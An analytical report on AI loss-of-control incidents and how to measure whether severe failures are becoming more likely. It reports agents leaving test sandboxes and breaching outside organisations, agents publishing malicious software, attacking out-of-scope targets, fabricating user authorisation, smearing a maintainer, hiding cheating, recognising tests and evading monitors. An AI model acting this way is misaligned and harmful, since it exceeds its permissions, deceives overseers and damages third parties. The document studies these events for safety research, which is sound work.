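The 698 scores thin out towards the top, much like the tiers of Heinrich's triangle.

| Score | What the score requires | Incidents | Incidents for each one at the next score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, of minor behaviour or of doubtful credibility | 516 | 3.4 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 | 5.2 |
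| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of multi-step misbehaviour or notable concealment | 29 | 29 |
| 8 | Very strong evidence of more severe or more clearly strategic behaviour | 1 | None at 9 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, covert and strategic behaviour | 0 | |

The score mainly measures the strength of the evidence, and severity affects it only in part, for example in the difference between a 6 and a 7. The model was instructed to rank a well-documented minor incident above a dramatic claim without evidence. If the scores were severity tiers, the growing steps would be reassuring, because each tier would be rarer relative to the one below it.

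The highest-scoring incident was far less harmful than one that scored lower. An AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and a volunteer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing the volunteer of prejudice. This incident scored 8 because it was well documented and plainly strategic. The gravest harm that Shaffer Shane and colleagues discuss is a murder-suicide. According to a lawsuit, an OpenAI chatbot had reinforced a user's paranoid beliefs beforehand. That incident, like all the others, scored 7 or lower.

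The shape of the table also partly reflects the model's scoring instructions, which were to choose the lower score when in doubt, keep scores of 7 or more uncommon, and keep 9s exceptionally rare. The top tiers would probably have contained few incidents whatever had happened in the world.

Selective reporting by users skews the data in the other direction. People are more likely to post about a deleted hard drive than about an agent that skipped an instruction, and many professionals can't share their employers' transcripts. The lower severity tiers are therefore probably missing more cases than the upper ones.

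The last step would be unreliable even with a perfect severity score, because it depends on a single incident. With 29 cases in one tier and 1 in the next, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 5 to more than 1,000.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues asked the model for a separate harm rating, on a scale from none to catastrophic. These ratings would be a much better basis for a pyramid, but they published no counts for them. The output format also offered only five labels, the highest being "very high", so the model could not label an incident catastrophic.

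### What caused the most harm

Most of the harm in the study was minor or easy to undo. Agents mainly worked with code and data, and people could often use backups to restore what an agent had deleted. The exceptions included a coding agent that wiped a user's whole drive, which held years of photographs and client work. Another agent gave about $270,000 of cryptocurrency to a stranger who had asked for far less. An internal coding tool at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt part of a system, causing a 13-hour outage.

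These damaging failures may not have involved scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the agents could have misinterpreted instructions or failed to foresee consequences. The drive was lost because the agent misread a request to clear a cache. Deliberate violations may still be more likely than errors to lead to a catastrophe. But the largest losses in this sample don't clearly come from violations, so an analyst who ignored ordinary errors would have missed much of the damage.

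The agent's access mattered more. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect harm to grow as companies let agents control infrastructure and larger sums of money, even if the agents' tendencies stay the same.

### Did severity worsen by July 2026?

The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to the British newspaper Eastern Eye. It still relied on users' posts on X, according to PhoneArena's summary of a late-August report in The Guardian. The only exact figures come from a less reliable source, 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, which gives 306 incidents for July, a rise of 93.67%, which implies 158 in June.

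Incidents were about as frequent in July as in the 32 days to 12 March, when the earlier study found 319, or about 10 a day. The daily rate had roughly halved by June before it recovered, although the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* calls the increase a record. If incidents had kept growing at 47% a month, July would have had nearly 2,000. On these figures, the rise from October to March did not continue, though the Observatory may have changed its method in the meantime.

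The claim that severity worsened has less support. The OECD's machine-written summary says the Observatory highlighted "worsening deception and misalignment", and 0dev mentions agents that fabricated a user's consent. But the earlier study already included a case in which Claude wrote itself a message authorising it to publish a website, deleted files in the process, and then claimed the user had written the message.

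The Observatory would need to publish its scores or harm ratings by month to show that severe cases had become a larger share of incidents. In the study, 30 of the 698 incidents (4.3%) scored 7 or more. At that rate, July would have had about 13 such incidents. A count well above 13 would suggest that scores had shifted, though not necessarily that harm had. The study has no monthly breakdown either. It reports that posts with credible evidence of an incident rose from 0.2% to 0.6% of those screened, but this doesn't show whether a larger share of incidents were severe.

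The number of recorded incidents rose, and the number of serious ones probably did too. There is no good evidence that the proportion that were serious changed.

### Breaches of outside organisations in summer 2026

The summer's most serious agent incidents are largely missing from these counts. Several became public in late July, too late for Atherton's roundup. The Observatory's published method also excludes experiments, and these incidents began as tests of what AI models could do. Dividing the Observatory's total by the number of breaches would therefore give a meaningless ratio.

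The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, describes the main cases in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment without permission and gained access to a live database while trying to complete a cybersecurity task. IST describes unauthorised access but no lasting damage.

Hugging Face's own defences, which also use AI, detected and contained the agents after they had taken about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and, in a joint statement with OpenAI on 21 July, named the models responsible. According to IST, OpenAI revealed in August that its agents had already collaborated on planning the attack in early May. If so, there was a warning sign about two months before the break-in.

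Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three breaches, each at a different organisation, involving six runs and three models. The earliest happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months or more. In one breach, the agent published harmful software that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 computers whose owners had no connection with the test. IST mentions no barrier that stopped the agents during these runs, and nobody was monitoring them in real time.

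The Anthropic search is unusual among AI incident records because it gives the total number of runs as well as the number of incidents. In six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, agents reached the internet because someone had misconfigured the test environment. Most of the other runs probably had no such misconfiguration, so the rate among runs that did must have been higher.

These failures are also hard to classify. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. In the case with the harmful software, the model reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, concluded that the environment was staged, and went ahead. An analyst could call this an honest mistake based on false instructions or a violation that the model rationalized.

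In the Hugging Face case, according to IST, OpenAI said that the weakness in its test environment was not new, and that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. The newer models got past it. The abandoned attempts were precursors, and the chance that such an attempt would lead to a breach appears to have risen between model generations. This is a single example, and persistence may have mattered as much as ability, but it is the clearest sign in the incident record that a ratio measured on older models can fail to hold for newer ones.

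### Precursors or a separate tier?

IST grades loss of control from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms that keep AI under control. It places the summer cases at Level 2. Incidents reach this level when they move from a test environment into real systems and several documented cases show the same warning sign. In these cases, the sign was that agents acquired resources without permission. IST also includes the UK AI Security Institute's test runs, in which a human reviewer rejected an agent's malicious code.

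The levels measure loss of control, not harm, so they can rank incidents very differently from a severity scale. The agent that wiped a drive may have done more lasting damage than the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face's database. But the first agent already had access to the drive, while OpenAI's agents had to escape from their test environment. The escape is therefore more informative for estimating the risk of a catastrophe in which people can't stop an AI system.

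*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, grades events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The summer cases would rank low on both scales. Hugging Face contained its intruders within days, and the harmful software was online for about an hour.

These cases are best treated as precursors to catastrophe, with their own q, and not as a separate severity tier. They were not near misses in the strict sense, because more than one further event was needed for a catastrophe. An agent would also have had to reach a system on which many lives depended, do great damage there, and keep going after people noticed. IST notes that the agents were trying to finish a task and had no broader goal.

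IST's scheme can't be used to estimate that q, because it gives no probability that a Level 2 event will progress to Level 5, and the level depends partly on how many cases people have found. Anthropic discovered its breaches only when it searched for them after the Hugging Face incident. IST asks whether similar incidents at two companies mean that their models have crossed a shared threshold of capability. They might, but the similarity may also arise because both companies were running demanding cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off, and both then investigated what had happened.

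A nuclear analyst would ask how often the remaining protections fail. In the Hugging Face incident, the protection that worked was the company's own, and Hugging Face is an AI company with unusually good means of detecting AI agents. IST warns that a similar intrusion at a less well-defended organisation could easily have caused more damage. The chance that the remaining protections fail, q, therefore depends on where an agent goes after it escapes.

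## Does the mix of mild and severe failures differ between weaker and stronger AI systems?

Public incident records can't show whether the mix differs between weaker and stronger systems, because nobody knows how much AI use they cover. Driverless car companies log their miles and laboratories count their test runs, so both can supply separate rates for mild and severe failures.

Driverless cars have a higher ratio of minor to serious crashes than human drivers do. For general-purpose AI models, the ratio of mild to severe failures may be falling as capability grows. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out a severe, unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its weaker predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, milder violations became rarer. But the two organisations used different tasks, so their results don't measure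 the ratio itself.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo, a robotaxi company, publishes the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The cars covered about 50 million miles without a human driver, and people drove about 222 billion miles in the same areas, excluding freeways.

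US rules required Waymo to report almost any contact, while people leave many crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars and kept the 64 that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

| Worst injury in the crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
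|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 0.86 | 2.35 | 63% (51–73%) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Death | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | Too few to tell |
| Unknown | 7 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 28% (from a 50% increase to a 66% reduction) |

Waymo had 3.1 crashes without injury for every injury crash, and human drivers had 1.6. Waymo's ratio was about twice as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 3.6 times. If all seven crashes of unknown severity caused injuries, Waymo's ratio drops to 2.0, and the difference from human drivers could easily be due to chance.

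The absence of deaths is very weak evidence that the fleet is less deadly than human drivers. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so an equally deadly fleet would have a 33% chance of having none.

Waymo has released crash figures for more than 270 million miles, up to the end of June 2026. It reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, an 82% reduction, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. An 82% reduction implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers. Waymo gives the human rate of serious crashes as 0.21 per million miles, which implies about 57 for human drivers and 3 for its own cars. Waymo therefore had about 62 injury crashes per serious one, compared with 18 for human drivers. But with only about three serious crashes, Waymo's true ratio could be anywhere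 from about 21 to 300.

These are the company's own numbers, but its journal articles report similar results. One covered 7.1 million miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes. Its successor, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. According to Teoh and colleagues, both articles added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figures. If that estimate is wrong for minor crashes, the human ratio will be wrong too.

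### Why the driverless ratio is higher

Part of the gap arises because driverless cars are often empty, so fewer people can get hurt. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect across several operators, in a sample with more serious crashes. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless crashes with people in the car, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. The remaining gap is too large to be chance, but trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time of day and speed.

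Road speed also affects the mix, because a slow collision is less likely to injure anyone, whoever is driving. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or lower, compared with about 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

Most of the crashes were not Waymo's failures either. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and might have been in another 5. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, while human drivers hit and were hit equally often. The severity of Waymo's crashes therefore reflects other people's mistakes at least as much as its own. Ten crashes are also too few to calculate a ratio of minor to severe software mistakes.

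Jang also shows how a severity rule designed for people can mislead when applied to a machine. Analysts often count a crash as serious if a vehicle was towed. US records contain 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Fleet operators collect a car whenever it can't continue on its own, even if only a sensor is damaged. When Jang counted any tow as severe, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, there were no severe reversing crashes.

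These comparisons are between a machine and people, who differ in much more than capability, so it is more relevant to compare earlier and later versions of the same system. Teoh and colleagues' rates imply that 6 of Waymo's 16 crashes in 2023 caused a known injury, and 8 of 47 in 2024. The number of crashes per injury crash thus rose from 2.7 to 5.9 in a year. A change this large would arise by chance about one time in six, and Waymo also expanded into new areas between the two years. The data are compatible with the ratio improving as the software does, but don't establish that it does.

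### Successive models on the same task

AISI tests AI agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026 that used seven models to compare an older range with a new one. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer refused to approve it.

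| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. If the runs had been independent, a difference as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol would have arisen by chance only about 2% of the time. The evidence is closer to one long episode and a few related ones than to ten separate failures, and it can't be divided into severity tiers.

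The test conditions also varied. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, although some agents broke rules even when they had everything needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI adds that the instructions named several systems as off limits but didn't explain what the agents could and couldn't do on the internet. If one model received more of the faulty descriptions than another, its rate would be higher for reasons unrelated to its capability.

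A later simulation provides a better comparison between generations. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. According to the technology news site The Next Web, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs and Sol in 6.3%. The models attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked to, and the classifiers were switched off.

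Astra is stronger than Sol at writing working attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests this skill, and far outperformed Sol on a newer set of 20 flaws.

Astra's attack rate was 4.6 times Sol's. The percentages are consistent with 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for Sol. If those were the counts, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would be about 1.4 to 15, so the increase is probably real but could be small or very large.

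The increase could also come from skill alone, because the reported rates count only completed attacks. If both models tried to attack in 30% of runs, Astra would need to succeed in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21% to produce those rates. Astra would then be no more inclined to attack than Sol, but its attempts would be much more dangerous. A count of failed attempts would show whether skill alone explains the increase, and would also supply the precursors needed for R.

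### Milder violations

A higher rate of severe violations doesn't by itself lower R. If milder violations had also become 4.6 times as common, the ratio would be unchanged.

In other cybersecurity evaluations, AISI has measured cheating, a broader class of violation that it defines as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. This covers both mild and severe cases. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested attempted to cheat at least sometimes. Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring, in 7.8%.

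Sol's 12.6% cheating rate comes from different tasks, where it may have had more or fewer opportunities to break the rules. If Sol had cheated at the same rate in the September simulation, it would have had two runs with a violation of any kind for each run with a severe one. Astra would have had to cheat in 58% of its runs to keep that ratio, and a lower rate would mean that R had fallen.

OpenAI's own measurements suggest that milder violations are becoming much rarer. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. Socket, which sells protection against such attacks, criticised OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out outside testers' less favourable findings.

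Mild violations can't have disappeared while severe ones multiplied in any one situation, because an attack on an out-of-scope system also goes beyond the authorised target. A model that does this in 29.2% of runs can't have an overall violation rate of 0% in the same runs. OpenAI's tests must therefore have contained few or none of the conditions that led Astra to attack in AISI's simulation, such as the task, the tools or the disabled classifiers.

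An average across both kinds of test would depend mostly on how many of each the tester ran. In a suite of 900 of OpenAI's authorisation tests and 100 of AISI's simulations, Sol would commit about 438 violations, 6 of them severe, and Astra would commit about 29, all severe. The total would fall by 93% from Sol to Astra, while severe violations would rise more than fourfold. With 100 authorisation tests and 900 simulations, the total would rise.

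The most plausible reading is that Astra follows explicit limits better than Sol in ordinary work but is more dangerous in the unusual conditions where it breaks them. That would lower R. However, this reading is a guess based on two sets of tests, and a single test that counted violations at each level of severity could prove it wrong.

### What developers report about alignment and risk

AI developers publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model and the risks they found. In Astra's system card, OpenAI calls the model better aligned than Sol (it behaves more as its developers intend) and better at staying within its authorised scope. It also reports that Astra is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions at work, such as losing data, making unauthorised payments or getting around controls.

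Although Astra behaved better in alignment tests, OpenAI classified it as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. The two results are compatible because the alignment tests measure the model's inclinations rather than its capability.

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and the one that posed its greatest alignment risk. Both can be true if the model misbehaves less often but can do far more damage when it does. If Anthropic is right, average misbehaviour scores fell while the risk they are meant to measure rose.

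These statements are weak evidence about R because they assess whole models and don't give a rate for each severity tier. A company could reach the same conclusion because R fell or because the model will have many more users. Test suites also change between models. OpenAI introduced new alignment evaluations for Astra. These allow a comparison with Sol if both models are tested on them, but they make a longer trend unreliable, much as revised methods did in the nuclear precursor program.

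Test suites are also better at measuring common failures than rare ones. OpenAI's alignment tests included a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would almost certainly appear in a simulation that size, but one that occurs once in a million would have only about a 5% chance of appearing. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability. A new model could improve on every common failure while a rare, severe one became ten times more frequent, and the average score would show only the improvement.

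### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. If it recognised every kind of test equally often, recorded mild and severe violations would fall by the same proportion, so the measured risk would be too low but the ratio of mild to severe violations would be correct.

Tests for mild violations are probably easier to recognise than tests for severe ones, because developers measure mild violations with many short, similar tasks, while testing for a severe attack usually requires a long simulation with realistic files and people. Suppose an older model and a newer one would each commit a mild violation on 20% of real tasks and a severe one on 2%, but commit neither when they recognise a test.

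| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Mild tests it recognises | 10% | 80% |
| Severe tests it recognises | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded mild violations | 18% | 4% |
| Recorded severe violations | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Apparent ratio | 10 | 2.5 |

In this example, the apparent ratio of mild to severe failures falls by a factor of four, although the models behave identically in real use. Recorded mild violations become rarer because the stronger model is better at recognising tests, not because it behaves better. If the severe tests were easier to recognise than the mild ones, the apparent ratio would rise instead.

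Believing it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In one of Anthropic's summer breaches, the agent went ahead with an attack because it had concluded that its surroundings were staged. AISI can't yet say how far the agents in its July runs believed they were in a fictional scenario, and describes the evidence as mixed. The same uncertainty applies to the September simulation. The 29.2% figure would overstate how often Astra would attack real targets if it attacked because it thought these were fake, and understate it if Astra recognised some of the runs as simulated and held back.

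Asking the models afterwards doesn't resolve the problem. Axios reports that models in AISI's cheating tests often failed to admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Researchers can instead read the reasoning a model writes while it works and separate the runs in which it mentions a test, but this misses any run in which the model recognised the test without writing that it had. OpenAI found that Astra could evade monitoring under adversarial conditions, and concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's written reasoning.

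## What evidence would show that the ratio has shifted?

Nobody can observe the ratio of AI precursors to catastrophes (R), because no AI catastrophe has occurred. Researchers testing for a shift have to use the incidents that do occur, such as minor and serious harms, and assume that any shift among them extends to catastrophes.

This assumption holds exactly under a power law. If each severity tier is ten times as harmful as the one below it, a fall in the tail exponent (α) from 1.2 to 1.0 raises the share of incidents that reach the next tier from 6.3% to 10% at every level. An analyst could therefore measure the change among fairly minor incidents.

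The ratio among the lower tiers of incidents can stay steady while catastrophes become more likely. This can happen when a change affects only the last steps before a catastrophe. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent make payments but requires a manager to approve any above $1 million. If the bank drops that requirement, the record of small wrong payments will look the same as before, while a ruinous one may have become ten times more likely. It can also happen if catastrophes come from a separate process, such as an agent that copies itself faster than people can remove the copies, or from a system that hides its aims.

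A change in the ratio between one pair of severity tiers may not extend to the next pair. In Britain in the 1990s, major injuries per workplace death fell, while injuries causing short absences from work rose relative to deaths.

### Comparing two groups of incidents

The basic test is to compare the share of incidents that were severe for a weaker model with the share for a stronger one. Raters should use one severity scale for both groups and should not know which model was involved. If they revise the scale, they need to rate the old incidents again.

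Both models must also have similar tasks and the same access, or the test will measure differences in tasks and access instead of capability. A company that introduces a new model gradually can arrange this by assigning tasks at random to the old and new models while both are in use.

An analyst can calculate the share of incidents that are severe without knowing how much people used each model, but can't tell whether a rise in that share means severe incidents became more frequent or minor ones became rarer. Suppose the older model had 1,000 incidents in a million runs, 43 of them severe. If the newer model has 500 incidents in a million runs, 43 of them severe, the severe share doubles from 4.3% to 8.6% only because minor incidents became rarer. If it has 1,000 incidents in a million runs, 86 of them severe, the share is also 8.6%, but severe incidents are twice as frequent.

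### How many incidents the test needs

If the true severe shares are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, each group needs about

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

incidents. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. In other words, the test has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding a real difference of the stated size.

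The table starts from 4.3%, the share of the Loss of Control Observatory's 698 incidents that scored 7 or more. Those scores mostly measure the strength of the evidence, so the figure is only a convenient starting point.

| Severe share with the older model | Incidents per group to detect a doubling | Severe incidents expected in the two groups | Incidents per group to detect a 50% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
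| 4.3% | 510 | 22 and 44 | 1,700 |
| 1% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 | 7,750 |
| 0.1% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 | 78,000 |
| 0.01% | 235,000 | 24 and 47 | 785,000 |

Detecting a doubling takes about 70 severe incidents in total, and that number hardly changes from row to row, however many minor incidents there are. Larger shifts are much easier to detect. Detecting a tenfold rise from 1 in 10,000 would take only about 11,000 incidents per group, of which roughly 1 would be severe in the older group and 11 in the newer one.

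The Observatory recorded about 300 incidents in July 2026. At that pace it could fill two groups of 510 in under four months, though it would need consistent harm ratings for each model. With only 100 incidents per group, the test would miss a doubling from 4.3% about three times in four, so finding no significant difference would be almost no evidence that the ratio was stable.

The formula also assumes that incidents are independent. In AISI's July tests, most of the unsanctioned actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. If incidents come in batches of *m* and the correlation within a batch is ρ, the required number of incidents grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With batches of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, and the required number rises from 510 to about 1,530.

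### Changes in reporting

A change in reporting can look like a shift in this test too. If users get used to minor failures and report only half of them, but still report every severe one, a severe share of 4.3% rises to 8.2% even though the model's behavior has not changed.

Seismologists face the same problem, because their instruments miss small earthquakes more often than large ones. They describe the mix of small and large earthquakes with the Gutenberg–Richter law:

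N(m) = 10^(a − b(m − m_c))

Here N(m) is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m, and m_c is the completeness threshold, the magnitude above which the record contains nearly every event. The constant a sets the total number above the threshold, and b sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. Worldwide, b is about 1, so each step down in magnitude brings ten times as many earthquakes. A lower b means large earthquakes make up a greater share of the total. If an analyst rated AI harms on a scale where each step meant ten times as much harm, b would equal the tail exponent α.

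Mirwald, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *SeismoStats*, give the standard estimator, which the seismologist Keiiti Aki published in 1965:

b = 0.434 / (average magnitude − m_c)

The average covers only events above the threshold, and 0.434 is the base-10 logarithm of *e*. If the law holds, the standard error is about b/√n for n events, so with 100 events it is about 10% of b. The estimator uses the size of every event, so it needs less data than a test that only sorts events into severe and minor. Distinguishing an α of 1.2 from an α of 1.0 would take about 480 events per group, compared with about 860 if the analyst recorded only whether each event was at least ten times as harmful as the threshold.

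The threshold matters because missing small events can greatly distort the extrapolation. Suppose b is 1, but the record lacks half of the events in the lowest step of the scale. An analyst who includes that step will estimate b at about 0.83. Over four steps, that estimate implies one extreme event per 2,000 incidents, when the true figure is one per 10,000. Starting one step higher removes the bias but discards most of the recorded events.

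Mirwald and colleagues describe three ways to choose the threshold:

- Find the magnitude with the most recorded events and add a small correction, usually 0.2.
- Raise the cut-off until b stops rising.
- Take the lowest cut-off above which the magnitudes are statistically consistent with the law.

These methods gave thresholds of 1.1, 1.5 and 1.6 when applied to Swiss earthquakes in 2024. With the b of 1.1 that Mirwald and colleagues estimated, only about 28% of earthquakes above magnitude 1.1 are also above 1.6, so an analyst who used the highest threshold instead of the lowest would lose most of the data.

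The threshold can also change over time. *Is Earthquake Replenishment Sufficient for Unbiased b-Value Estimation?* (Prabowo and Petrillo, 2026) examines the period after a large earthquake, when overlapping signals hide small aftershocks. In its simulations, the threshold is at least 3.1 an hour after a magnitude 7.2 earthquake and may still be about 1.2 a day later. The paper compares two remedies on 500 simulated sequences with a known b. Reconstructing the missing events greatly improved the standard estimate but left a small bias. Methods that compare each earthquake with a later, larger one recovered the correct b from the incomplete record. They work because instruments that detected the smaller earthquake would very probably have detected the larger one too.

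The threshold for recording an AI incident could rise or fall after a major event. Journalists covering a large breach may ignore smaller ones, but the breach may also prompt companies to search their logs, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face incident. Comparing each incident with a later, more harmful one might help if both came from the same source and reporting had not become less thorough in between. This would also require a finer measure of harm than a five-point rating, and financial losses would be the easiest to start with.

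An analyst can estimate how complete an incident record is, without assuming a power law, by comparing it with a second source. Suppose a company's automated monitors record 60 serious incidents and its users report 50, of which 40 are also in the monitors' record. The monitors caught 80% of the incidents that users reported, so the true total is probably about 60 / 0.8 = 75. If the monitors record 600 minor incidents but catch only 20% of those that users report, the true total is about 3,000. The ratio of minor to serious incidents is then 40, whereas the monitors' record alone gives 10. The estimate of completeness will be too high if reports from one source feed into the other, or if both tend to pick up the same conspicuous incidents.

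Two sources are also necessary in practice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that improved its monitors could therefore record many more minor incidents even if its systems behaved the same as before.

### Small cracks before a large slip

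In rock, the ratio of small to large events changes with the underlying conditions, and the change can be detected from the small events. In *Acoustic emissions document stress changes over many seismic cycles in stick-slip experiments*, Goebel, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013) compressed cylinders of fractured rock about 4 cm wide and 11 cm tall. Stress built up until the two sides of the fracture slipped past each other, then built up again. They used sixteen sensors to locate 34,000 to 98,000 tiny cracking events in each sample.

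As the stress rose, b fell, so a growing share of the cracks were large. When the rock slipped, b jumped back up. In a sample with six large slips, the correlation between stress and b was −0.84. Each estimate of b there used 1,200 events, which gives a standard error of about 3%. Across all four samples, b also tended to rise more when the slip released more stress.

*On the stress dependence of the earthquake b value* (2015) extends the relationship to natural earthquakes. It combines values of b measured at different depths with a model of the stress there, and finds that

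b = 1.23 − 0.0012 × differential stress

with the stress in megapascals. An extra 100 megapascals would lower b by 0.12. Over four steps of magnitude, that would cut the number of small earthquakes per large one by a factor of three.

It is much less clear that changes in b over time can warn of a natural earthquake. Goebel and colleagues cite a 2007 study that found no significant power to predict earthquakes of magnitude 4.0 to 6.2. They add that researchers found many reported drops in b by looking for anomalies after a large earthquake, and that such findings would not survive rigorous testing. People analyzing AI incidents could easily make the same mistake by choosing the severity cut-off or the comparison period after a serious incident, so they should choose both beforehand.

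The laboratory results are encouraging for monitoring lower tiers, but in rock, events of every size come from the same process, the growth and joining of cracks. We do not yet know whether minor and catastrophic AI failures also share causes.

### Other signs of a shift

Investigators can also look at how incidents unfold, which may reveal a change before enough severe ones have occurred to count.

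| What investigators record | Suggests that R has fallen | Suggests that R is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers defeated per incident | Incidents get past more barriers | Each barrier stops the same share as before |
| Time to detection | Incidents run for longer before anyone notices | Detection times stay about the same |
| What stopped each near miss | Luck stopped a larger share | Planned barriers stopped the same share |
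| Cause | More incidents have causes that nobody had listed | Nearly all have familiar causes |
| Milder forerunners | Severe incidents occur without any | Similar milder incidents preceded nearly all severe ones |

Barrier records are probably the most useful evidence because a shift can be detected from far fewer incidents. In the earlier example, four independent barriers each fail one time in ten. If a stronger model gets past the first barrier twice as often, its failure rate rises from 10% to 20%, and q doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. Detecting the change would take about 235,000 incidents per group using final outcomes, but about 200 using the first barrier's failure rate.

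This shortcut requires a log of every attempt, including the failed ones. For example, the log should include the attempts by OpenAI's earlier models, which reached the same obstacle as the models that later broke into Hugging Face but gave up. The shortcut also requires the other barriers to be as strong as before. If a company loses one barrier but adds a better one behind it, its system may be safer even though incidents now get further.

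Slow detection matters because it gives an incident more time to develop. Suppose an agent that has broken into a system has a 1% chance each day of doing serious damage. If defenders stop it after four and a half days, as at Hugging Face, the chance of serious damage is about 4%. If nobody notices for three months, it is about 60%. However, detection times exist only for incidents that somebody eventually detected. When a thorough search of old logs uncovers incidents that went unnoticed for months, the average detection time can rise even though detection has improved.

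Luck is harder to record than a working safeguard because someone must judge what would otherwise have happened. An agent trying to delete a hospital's records might be stopped by an access limit, or it might mistype the folder name and delete an empty folder instead. In the second case, only luck protected the records. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses and that no widely adopted system does so for AI, so nobody can calculate what share of AI near misses avoided harm by luck.

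A growing number of unfamiliar causes would suggest that the list of paths to catastrophe is incomplete, but the categories could also be out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a technology-based classification designed before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Investigators can reduce this problem by asking whether a new incident got past barriers in a way that no earlier one had, whatever technology was involved.

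Severe incidents without milder precursors would be the most troubling sign, because they would undermine the precursor method. The Hugging Face break-in had precursors, including the abandoned attempts and the plans that agents had apparently made together in May. This is modest evidence that precursors still appear before serious events, though people failed to act on them. Even if ten severe incidents all had precursors, the share of such incidents without any could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Investigators who search hard enough after an incident will nearly always find something that resembles a precursor, so they need to define in advance what counts.

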